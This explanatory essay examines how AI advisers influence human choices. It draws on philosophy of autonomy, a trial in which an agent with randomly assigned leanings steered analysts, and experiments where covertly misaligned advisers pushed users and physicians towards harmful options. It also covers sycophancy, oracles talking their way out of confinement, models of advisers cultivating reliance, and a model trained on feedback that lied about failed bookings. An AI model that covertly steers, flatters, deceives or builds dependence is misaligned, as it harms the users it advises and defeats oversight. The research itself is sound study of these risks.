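Andy Clark applied the idea to chatbots and similar systems in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that people have always built thinking systems that combine their brains with outside resources, and that new tools can expand what people can think. He gave the example of human Go players, who became more inventive after programs surpassed them and did more than copy the programs' moves. He also said that people need to get better at judging which of these resources to trust. If a person and an AI system together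 make up one thinker, it is unclear which one is using the other.

Ruth's single request does not fit this picture very well. The system was not a constant part of her thinking, and it gave her a conclusion she had never considered, whereas Otto finds in his notebook what he wrote there himself. Her case would fit better if she had spent years recording her plans in the system and developing her ideas with it, so that she could hardly tell which ones were originally hers.

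The obvious objection is that Otto owns his notebook and nobody else rewrites it, while a company owns Ruth's system, can change it without telling her, and may have reasons to favour some careers. Margaryan's point that machines are not agents is a weaker objection to the extended mind, because a notebook can be part of Otto's mind without being an agent.

Someone who accepts the extended mind can also accept the point about ownership. People's brains are still their own even though parents and advertisers also leave biases in them. But if the system is part of Ruth's mind, a company that secretly retrains it is tampering with her mind, which seems worse than giving her bad advice. Even if it makes no sense to ask whether Ruth or the system is in charge, one can still ask how much of her thinking the company controls.

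### Power that does not take power away

To explain when powerful AI systems would disempower people in general, and when they would be more like the basketball coach, Bales distinguishes two meanings of power. "Power-to" is the ability to do a wide range of things, while "power-over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power-to, but the patients gain it as well. By contrast, illegitimate power over someone, which Bales calls domination, always leaves somebody dominated.

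A simple argument that AI systems will disempower humans conflates power-to with domination. Its first premise is that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, which is a claim about power-to. Its second is that one party's gain must be another's loss, which is true only of domination.

Bales does think AI systems could move from one kind of power to the other, by using their abilities to control people or by taking resources that people need. But controlling people would benefit only systems in a middle range of ability, and that range may not exist. Weaker systems could not manage it, and much stronger ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. Even in the middle range, a system might do better by trading with people than by using force, as countries often do with each other.

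Taking resources does not depend on that middle range, because a system can deprive people of what they need even if its goals require nothing of them. But it would do so on a large scale only if its goals were very broad. For example, a system with the goal of making as much money as possible always has a use for more resources, unlike one with the goal of giving good advice about a single share trade in the next minute.

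By these definitions Ruth has probably gained power-to, since she now has a better life than she would have made alone. The system also had some power over her, because it got her to do something she would not otherwise have done. Bales uses two views in the work of the philosopher Amy Allen to decide whether that was domination. On the first, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit, while the second requires only that the person actually benefits. If the system chose pharmacy for Ruth's sake, its power over her was not domination on either view.

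### Two changes to Ruth's story

The accounts differ more clearly in two variations of Ruth's case. In the first, the advice is just as good, but she cannot judge it and has nobody else to ask. In the second, pharmacy and physiotherapy would suit her equally well, and the system picks pharmacy because a hospital chain pays its developer.

| Account | Ruth cannot check the advice | A payment breaks the tie |
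|---|---|---|
| Raz | She may still do better by following it, but she cannot make exceptions for clear mistakes | She does no worse by her own reasons, although they did not settle the choice |
| Pettit | She is unfree, however good the advice is | She is unfree unless she could have discovered the payment and objected |
| Extended mind | Automatic trust makes the system a better candidate for being part of her mind | If the system is part of her mind, an outsider is influencing her thinking from within |
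| Bales | She gains power-to, but whoever controls the system may have illegitimate power over her | It is domination if power must be used for her benefit, but perhaps not if it is enough that she benefits |

In the first variation, the accounts differ most on trust. The less Ruth questions the system, the better it meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions, and the more easily someone can mislead her through it. Clark's advice to judge tools carefully would reduce that danger, but a tool that Ruth has to keep questioning is less like her own memory.

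The payment is hard to object to if all that matters is how well Ruth's life goes, because physiotherapy would have been no better for her. Pettit's account more easily explains what is wrong with it, because a company decided something important in her life for its own reasons and she could do nothing about it. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, the payment would matter if it left her with a false belief, such as that the system had chosen pharmacy on its merits.

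Pettit's account therefore seems better for judging whether Ruth is in control. Raz's account helps explain why she might reasonably give up some control anyway, at least over matters she does not need to decide for herself.

Ruth could keep more of the decision by asking the system to suggest several careers, with the case for each, and choosing among them. She might then pick journalism and be less happy, but the choice would be much more her own. The system would still decide which careers were on the list and how attractive each one sounded.

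## How a system's leanings settle decisions left to the user

An AI system can settle a decision it leaves to the user by choosing which options to offer. Suppose 20 careers are realistic for Ruth, and she asks the system for three to choose from. It rules out the other 17 before she starts. If it picked the three at random, they would include her favourite only 15% of the time, and otherwise she would choose freely among careers she liked less. A system that leaned towards pharmacy could leave her even less choice by listing it with two careers she was sure to reject.

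What people hear first also matters. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

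Advisers also supply reasons. When people have to explain a choice to a manager or spouse, the adviser's argument is the easiest one to use. After repeating it a few times, they may forget where it came from.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Researchers can test whether an adviser's leanings affect people's decisions by giving similar people advisers with randomly chosen leanings. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported such a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They wanted to test the common assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter when an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, according to their summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude.

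The 50 participants were professional analysts with experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In their task, a fictional cooperative offered its member farms optional, subsidised advice. Each analyst had to estimate how much the advice raised productivity, then recommend either extending the programme to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

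The analysts had to make four choices to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and the last column of the table gives examples of how each choice could change the result.

| Choice | Options | How it could change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Farms that follow the advice may grow more but also spend more |
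| Method of comparison | Compare results after adjusting for known differences between farms, or compare how much each group's results changed over time | If well-run farms were the first to join, the first method may credit the programme with their head start |
| Farms covered | Only the enrolled farms, or the full membership | Farms that joined may have had the most to gain |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | Advice that mainly helps large farms looks better when large farms count for more |

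For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know about the flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its assigned option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

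On the four analytical choices, analysts picked the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. The researchers' main measure was how much more often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, roughly 86% minus 14%. If no analyst picked an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip that set the agent's leaning settled 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and that option matched the agent's leaning half the time.

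The agent needed no tricks to influence the analysts' decisions. In 77% of the decisions, it stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and the analysts often did not ask. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about other options.

Part of the 86% is probably because the analysts didn't care much which option they chose. Both options were defensible, the farms were fictional, and an analyst with no opinion lost nothing by accepting a suggestion. But indifference explains less well why analysts who had already taken a side changed their minds. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Because the agent usually spoke first, this result probably comes from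 fewer than 50 of the roughly 200 analytical decisions.

The trial did not include analysts who worked with a human colleague instead of an agent. A confident colleague who spoke first and argued for one side might also have had a large effect. But people who overrule a colleague risk causing offence or looking ignorant, whereas overruling an agent takes one sentence. So the analysts deferred even though they had less social reason to. On the other hand, few colleagues would also write all the code, and it may be easier to go along with whoever is doing the work.

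### From four choices to a recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's lean had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. The result is compatible with anything from no effect to one roughly twice as large as the one measured.

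Even so, the analysts may not have made up their own minds at the end. By then they had an estimate, and they knew what the board wanted to see. Suppose the advice raised yields by 5% per hectare but by only 2% per dollar, because farms that followed it bought more fertiliser. An analyst who measured productivity per hectare would recommend extending the programme, and one who measured it per dollar would recommend ending it. Neither would have made a mistake, and the agent would not have to persuade them of anything more.

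A small direct effect can therefore hide a large indirect one. Suppose 80% of the estimates fall clearly above or below the board's threshold and the analysts follow them, while in the other 20% the analysts do whatever the agent suggests. The agent's final lean would then change recommendations by 20 percentage points, close to the 17 in the trial, even if its earlier leans had determined all of the clear estimates.

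To look for such an indirect effect, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict the recommendations using only the leans on the four analytical choices, which were set by coin flips. They got 82% right. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have got 61% right, so knowing the leans let them correctly predict the recommendations of about ten more of the 50 analysts. This analysis was exploratory, and the four leans can combine in 16 ways, which leaves only about three analysts for each combination. The exact figure may well change in a larger trial, but one would expect an effect of this kind if the choices influence the estimate at all.

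The researchers also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. It seemed to make this 23 points more likely, but the evidence is even weaker (p = 0.110).

Many of the people Wheeler and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to do the work and a person to make the final decision. In this trial, the agent's direct advice influenced the final decision less than any other. An organisation that reserved only that decision for a person would have left the four earlier choices, and much of the result, to the agent.

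Human researchers can influence conclusions in the same way. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau found that the teams' results depended heavily on the researchers' prior beliefs about the question. These beliefs affected the results through eight choices, such as which survey years to include. By contrast, when the experimenters gave two AI coding agents an anti-immigration belief, the agents' average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. A human collaborator with strong political views might therefore distort an analysis more than an agent told to hold the same views. The agents in the coin-flip trial had more specific instructions about which option to favour at each step.

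### Whose judgement was it?

The agent spoke first in 77% of decisions. After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time it leaned toward an option were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

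The participants recalled most of their choices accurately. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six guessed the researchers were studying AI's influence on people, though none suspected a coin flip.

The figures do not quite show what Wright concludes, that the analysts were apparently passing off the agent's reasoning as their own without being aware of it. An analyst who found the agent's argument convincing could repeat it while knowing where it came from, just as a doctor explaining a prescription cites the evidence for the drug, usually without mentioning the lecturer who taught it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

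The difference matters little to anyone who has to rely on the report. The cooperative's board would see a competent analyst's name and a sensible argument for measuring yield per hectare, but it couldn't know that the same analyst would probably have argued for yield per dollar if the coin had fallen the other way. The estate agents' denials suggest that, even before AI, asking experts how much something influenced them would not have helped the board much.

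### Fewer mistakes

The analysts who used the agent did better work in other respects. In a small comparison group that did the task without AI, 55% of analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65, as 凤凰网 reports.

So a client choosing between the two groups should probably prefer the analysts with the agent, whatever its leanings, because a serious flaw can make a result worthless, while a leaning only selects among results that a competent person could defend. This argument is much like Raz's case for following an authority, and both work best when it doesn't matter much who decides. Who decides does matter if the board cares about small farms and the agent has persuaded the analyst to weight by production. The board could have chosen the weighting itself, but it would have needed to know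 that the question had come up.

The trial was limited to one task with synthetic data, and its agent had instructions to advocate, which ordinary agents do not. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and just under a third had two years of experience in analysis or less. People who knew the cooperative might have had firmer views about what to measure. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how far analysts followed the agent, but with 50 people the researchers could have missed small or moderate differences.

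The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Such a choice is unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but it could have affected the smaller effects.

### Leans that nobody assigned

The researchers assigned the agent's leans by coin, so different analysts got different leans, which would be unusual outside an experiment. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts using the same agent would therefore get much the same suggestions.

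Suppose that analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four analytical choices. Two of them would then agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both instead used an agent with the same leans and followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on any one choice 76% of the time and on all four 33% of the time. A reader of both reports might take the second as independent confirmation of the first. The real increase in agreement is probably smaller, because an agent not instructed to advocate may argue less firmly for the options it leans towards.

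Human advisers can also share leanings, for instance if they trained at the same university or read the same textbook. But a client who wants a different view can usually find an adviser who trained elsewhere, and may know enough about the profession to look for one. A user of AI systems would first have to find out which ones lean differently.

Some leanings depend on who the user is. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 experiments in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for imaginary users. The agents had access to personal information such as a profile and emails. Without being told to, eight of the 13 systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users when the requests were otherwise identical. More capable models were no better, and Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agent in the coin-flip trial, showed the largest effect.

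Some agents let a user's apparent wealth influence their choice of flight even when the user has asked for the cheapest option, so the outcome does not fully follow the user's stated aim. Without such a request, considering wealth could be a reasonable way to guess what the user wants, since a wealthy traveller may well prefer the more comfortable flight.

A salesperson who thinks a customer is rich may also suggest something more expensive. Customers can protect themselves by telling the salesperson little about their finances, but the agents inferred wealth even from emails unrelated to the purchase. Blocking the agents' access to financial details removed most of the difference, but blocking only other details did not. For insurance, blocking only other details could increase the difference by up to 40%, because the agents relied more on the remaining clues.

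### Advisers with a hidden aim

In the coin-flip trial, following the agent did the analysts no obvious harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested AI advisers that worked against the people they advised. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the experiment in September 2026 under a new title, *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

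Each of the 233 participants worked through three hypothetical decisions. Some made financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker or weight-loss medication to choose, and others made emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three poor ones. A poor product might lock the buyer into a subscription, and a poor response to criticism might be to blame oneself. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

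Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes three groups of participants. The first group had a neutral adviser. The second group's adviser had a hidden aim. Its instructions awarded it 100 points if the user ended up with a particular poor option, 50 for either of the other poor ones and none for the good one. The third group's adviser had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The advisers also had a profile of each participant's personality.

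Participants whose adviser had a hidden aim were more likely to end up preferring a poor option than those with the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic reports that the gap reached 38 points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. The odds of preferring a poor option were about five to eight times as high with the hidden-aim adviser. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reported this as people choosing badly five to eight times as often, which overstates the effect. Five times the odds would raise a share of 15% to 47%, about three times as many people.

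Most participants still thought the adviser had helped them. In the financial scenarios, 87% of those with the simpler misaligned adviser called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser used tactics and 98% of those with the neutral adviser. The neutral adviser's rating was justified, since Sabour and colleagues found that 32% of financial choices moved to the good option after people talked to it, compared with only about 5% for the misaligned advisers.

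The psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser used tactics, compared with 13% when it had only the hidden aim. A developer who wanted to steer users might therefore do better to leave the tactics out.

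All three advisers were AI systems, so the experiment cannot show whether a person with the same aim would have done as well. Salespeople on commission have such an aim, but most buyers know about the commission and allow for it to some extent, whereas these participants had no particular reason to suspect the adviser. They also had nothing at stake, because the options they rated were imaginary.

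Doctors were no harder to mislead. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians work on anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their field of expertise. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones. Harmful decisions rose from 2% under the first set to 49% under the second, and correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. Experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision when the model was steering them towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

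These decisions had right answers, so knowledge should have helped the physicians more than it helped the analysts. The physicians might have resisted better with real patients or more time. Again, there was no human adviser for comparison. A senior consultant could presumably mislead junior colleagues just as badly, but only one team at a time, and would risk losing a medical licence.

### When the choice is real

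*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), a trial that did include human advisers, found much less influence. Participants made a donation decision with real consequences after discussing it with an AI chatbot, with another person or with nobody. The chatbots gave more facts, stated their opinion more often and did more to justify their recommendations than the human advisers. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and also more sycophantic (inclined to flatter). Yet donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

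So people can admire an adviser and still do what they would have done anyway. Many people also have settled habits about how much to give to charity, but not about which of two statistical methods to use. But the trial didn't assign the chatbots a lean, so if some encouraged people to give more and others to give less, the effects could have cancelled out and the comparison would have missed them. Repeating the trial with randomly assigned leans, real money and a human group would help show whether an adviser's lean changes how much people give.

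Chatbots often lean towards whatever the user already thinks, and this leaning is harder to recognise. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which AI models giving advice about personal conflicts were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's existing view. Participants who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise and more convinced they were right.

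A system can direct people by agreeing with them. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister and is half inclined to apologise might do so if a friend said "you were rather harsh", but not if a chatbot said the anger was understandable. The person wants to stay on good terms with her in both cases, but the outcome depends on which way the adviser leans. Flattering friends would do the same damage, though on these figures a chatbot is more likely than a person to take the user's side.

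### Opinions and politics

Software can change people's opinions without giving any advice. Researchers tested the effect of biased autocomplete suggestions in experiments with more than 2,500 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the participants' essays mirrored the software's bias and that their views moved towards it. They were unaware of the influence, and neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards stopped it. The research appeared in the journal *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

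This resembles the analysts' reuse of the agent's arguments, except that here people saw the words while they were still working out what they thought. Someone who accepts a suggested ending to a sentence has written an argument for a position, and may then come to believe it. There is no close human equivalent, because people would soon notice a co-author who kept finishing their sentences with arguments for fracking, and most would ask the co-author to stop.

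An assistant that aims to please would push different users in different political directions. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* works out the consequences in an economic model. In the model, the AI system has more information than the user about some fact that matters to them, and it gives weight both to accuracy and to how well off the user feels, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

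When an assistant slants its answers toward users' politics, those who don't expect it mistake political agreement for information, and their politics begin to distort their beliefs about facts. Users who expect the slant can correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser. For example, if an assistant tells government supporters that crime is falling almost regardless of the statistics, a supporter who knows this can ignore the answer but can't use it to work out what the statistics show.

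The model would apply equally to a human adviser with the same motives, and aides have long had a reputation for telling politicians what they want to hear. Partisan newspapers do something similar for their readers. But everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same front page, which their neighbours can read and object to, while a chatbot's answer may have only one reader.

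## How an adviser gains influence over repeated use

None of the trials described so far tracked people over months of using the same adviser. Someone who consults an assistant every day may come to follow its advice more readily, and its leanings would then determine more of what that person does.

### An AI that can only answer questions

AI safety researchers use the word "oracle" for a system that can only answer questions. An oracle cannot send money or run programs, so nothing happens unless a person reads an answer and chooses to act on it. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly proposed that people confine superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, and examine their results before using them.

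In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that confining a superhuman AI was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would be 114 years for the prisoner, who could surely use that time to devise "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

Later researchers took the proposal more seriously but shared the worry. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable challenges even with such a limited design. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke explained the main difficulty, which is that even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through its answers. They mention informal experiments in which one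 person, playing the oracle, tried to persuade another to release it and succeeded surprisingly often.

An oracle is safer if its users don't fully trust it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this by giving a chess player an adviser that may want the player either to win or to lose. The player doesn't know which, and hostile advisers are common enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. A player who checks each suggested move might still benefit from some of the advice, but would probably do badly if they got used to the adviser and stopped checking.

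### How reliance grows

Oberman, whose paper is the source of the driver example, modelled what happens when people gradually stop second-guessing an adviser. The model tracks a number, ε (epsilon), which is the fraction of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round of advice, the user does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. From one round to the next, reliance changes as follows:

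next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades in a round, and η (eta) measures how strongly a message builds new reliance. Messages that flatter the user or encourage them to come back before deciding have a high η. The formula multiplies η by 1 − ε, the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, because only that share can start to follow it.

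Suppose ε starts at 0.1, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. In the first round, the old reliance decays to 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 and the message adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so ε rises to 0.188. It reaches 0.265 after two rounds and passes one half after seven. Growth slows as ε approaches η/(η + δ) = 0.1/0.12 = 0.833, the level at which each round adds as much reliance as it removes. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, ε would shrink by 2% a round and take 105 rounds to return to 0.1.

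These numbers are illustrative, and Oberman calls the formula a caricature. People trust an assistant on some subjects and not others, which a single number cannot represent.

### What the user can still guarantee

Oberman defines the user's power as the value the user can still guarantee. To calculate it, the user chooses the best possible plan, and then the adviser chooses the messages that would damage that plan most.

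A student wants to solve his maths problems himself. He values an evening at 1 if he does so and at 0 if he copies the answers. Without an adviser, he would always do the work. The worst adviser would always tell him to copy. If ε = 0.188, he would then copy on 18.8% of evenings, so he can guarantee himself an average of 0.812 per evening.

If the adviser instead always encourages him to do the work, he gets the full 1, but he is still guaranteed only 0.812. The adviser is then like Pettit's kind master. Oberman writes of such kindness that "the person could not resist if it stopped".

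The guarantee cannot rise as the adviser's influence, ε, rises. An adviser with more influence can do everything that one with less can do, by using the extra influence to recommend whatever the user was going to do anyway. It may also be able to do more harm, so the worst case stays the same or gets worse. The argument requires that the adviser be able to recommend anything the user might do, as a chatbot can. The argument would fail for an adviser that wanted the student to work but could only say "copy".

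Even a little influence can cause large losses if mistakes have lasting effects, because one bad step can leave the user worse off in every later round. Oberman discounts the future by a factor γ (gamma), so something worth 1 now is worth γ one round later. If ε is the adviser's influence, the total loss of guaranteed value is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, a lifetime of perfect rounds is worth 10, and an adviser with only 5% influence could take away up to 5 of that.

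### When building reliance pays

Oberman gives the adviser its first reason to build reliance by rewarding it for the user's approval. Users who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate the same answer higher, so approval rises by α (alpha) for each unit of ε. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or send a message that builds reliance but is slightly less useful and so earns c less approval.

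Cultivating is thus an investment. The message costs c now, and if the user starts with no reliance, it raises approval by αη in every later round. In a session of n rounds without fading, it pays if

αη(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) > c.

In Oberman's example, α = 1, η = 0.01, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The table shows what the adviser would lose and gain by sending one cultivating message in the first round.

| Length of session | Approval lost now | Later approval gained | Does it pay? |
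|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 | No |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 | Yes |
| No end | 0.100 | 0.190 | Yes |

An adviser that maximises approval will therefore cultivate only when a session lasts at least sixteen rounds. In a sixteen-round session, the best policy is to cultivate once, at the start, which changes the user only slightly, bringing ε to 1%. In a hundred-round session, the adviser would cultivate for the first 54 rounds and bring ε to about 42%.

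If the relationship has no fixed end, the result depends on γ, the weight the adviser gives to the future. With these numbers, the adviser never cultivates if γ is below c/(αη + c), or about 0.909. At γ = 0.95 it cultivates for 64 rounds and stops with ε at about 47%, because the remaining gain is too small to justify continuing. At γ = 0.99 it continues for 229 rounds, and ε reaches 90%. So the same system, with the same reward, could be harmless as a help desk that people use once but take over most of a person's decisions as a lifelong assistant.

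Human advisers can have this incentive too. A tutor who charges by the lesson earns more from a pupil who never learns to study alone. Oberman also compares the adviser to a firm that sells cheaply at first to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. Rival firms can limit what such a firm gains, and rival chatbots might do the same, but the model includes only one adviser.

### What caps and resets secure

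A developer might try to make an adviser safe by testing it before release. Suppose the test shows that users mostly ignore the adviser, so ε, the share of their behaviour that follows its advice, is small. Suppose it also shows that no single message can change behaviour by more than the current ε. This limit holds for any message, because a message can only affect the behaviour that follows advice. But although users mostly ignored the adviser during the test, its messages can raise ε afterwards.

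Checking what each message gets people to do would not help much either. An adviser that says "Good plan, and do run tomorrow's past me as well" is approving what the user already intended to do, so the message doesn't change what the user does that day, but it may still make them rely more on the adviser.

Oberman shows that two other safeguards do give the user some guarantee. One is a cap, an outside limit that keeps ε below a fixed level however long the relationship lasts. With a cap of 0.1, the student can always guarantee himself 0.9 per evening. The general guarantee is much weaker when mistakes have lasting effects. At γ = 0.95, a perfect future is worth 20, but the formula for the maximum loss under a cap of 0.1 gives 40, so it doesn't rule out losing everything. The cap would have to be below 0.05 for the formula to guarantee the user any value.

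A cap also cannot undo what has already happened. Suppose an adviser keeps telling a user to leave a job they could never get back, and each time the user has a 10% chance of following the advice. After twenty rounds, there is an 88% chance that they have left, even though ε never went above 0.1. The adviser may also still gain by building reliance up to the cap. Oberman points out that if a regulator or company enforces the cap, its own staff may depend on similar advisers.

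A reset returns ε to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If it returns ε to zero every fifteen rounds, the adviser in the example has no reason to cultivate. But an adviser that cultivates for some other reason, such as a developer's instructions, can still gain a lot of influence between resets. With η = 0.1, fourteen cultivating messages would raise ε from zero to 77% by the fifteenth round.

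Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but wiping a chatbot's memory probably would not reset ε, because ε describes the user's habits. A driver used to following a phone's directions still does not check the route after getting a new phone. Deleting what the system knows about someone might make its messages less persuasive, but resetting ε would seem to require the user to stop using the adviser for a while.

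Both safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice as well as bad and a reset erases useful knowledge of the user. Neither stops people losing skills they no longer practise.

It might be better to remove the incentive. If approval did not rise with reliance (α = 0), an adviser in this model would never cultivate that reliance. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that would have this property, because it earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. One could train such a system to forecast rainfall by scoring it against the weather, but it would be much harder to score an unread answer to Ruth's question about her career.

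### What the model leaves out

The driver came to rely on the assistant because its directions were usually right. In Oberman's model, the most helpful answer builds no reliance. Oberman ignores the quality of advice on purpose, so that the guarantees hold however good or bad it is. But if good answers also build reliance, an adviser would gain influence even with no incentive to seek it, and short sessions would not prevent this. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some reason to expect that good answers do build reliance, because the principal in it studies less when her subordinate is able. Users who catch an adviser's mistakes presumably rely on it less afterwards, and Oberman's model leaves that out too.

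The model also covers only users who either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. A driver told to turn left might instead guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman shows that users who can reason this way can guarantee themselves at least as much as users who cannot. The advantage disappears at ε = 1, when they always do as the adviser says. It is not known whether their guarantee falls steadily before that point.

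But reasoning about advice does not always protect people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. Each user starts undecided between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In every round, the user gives an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks the evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the user's opinion.

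In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, each piece of evidence is one and a half times as likely to occur if the claim it supports is true as if it is false. A user who believes the chatbot is impartial therefore goes from 50% to 60% confidence after one supporting message. Twelve more messages for the false claim than against it are enough to bring the user above 99%. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. This happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was.

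The chatbot in this simulation agrees with what the user says, without aiming to convince them of anything. The user becomes a little more confident, and their next message gives the chatbot more to agree with. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not end it, because it could still choose which facts to mention. Telling users that it might be sycophantic also helped only in part.

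The simulation cannot show how often this happens to real people, who can also ask a friend or read a newspaper. But some real cases look similar. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy, but his delusion kept growing. So because Oberman left out users who reason, the simulation may make advisers look more or less dangerous than they are.

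What users want may also change, a possibility Oberman leaves for future work. If the student comes to prefer copying, he has lost a great deal judged by his original aim, but someone who compared the outcome with his current aim would find nothing wrong.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting such changes by comparing how a person's preferences develop with a given system to how they would have developed under some baseline. The limit applies to both the total difference and the shift in any single step. Where researchers cannot observe preferences directly, they could compare what people choose in the same situation. The hard part is choosing the baseline. The student in the example has changed a lot compared with one who has never used an assistant, but he may hardly have changed compared with one whose classmates all copy.

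### Whether training supplies the incentive

Oberman's adviser encourages reliance because it maximises approval over a long relationship. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, usually from people they pay. They also have a growing interest in using feedback from ordinary users, which is free and plentiful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get more positive ratings from simulated users. When a flight booking failed, the model learned to say that it had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It also learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

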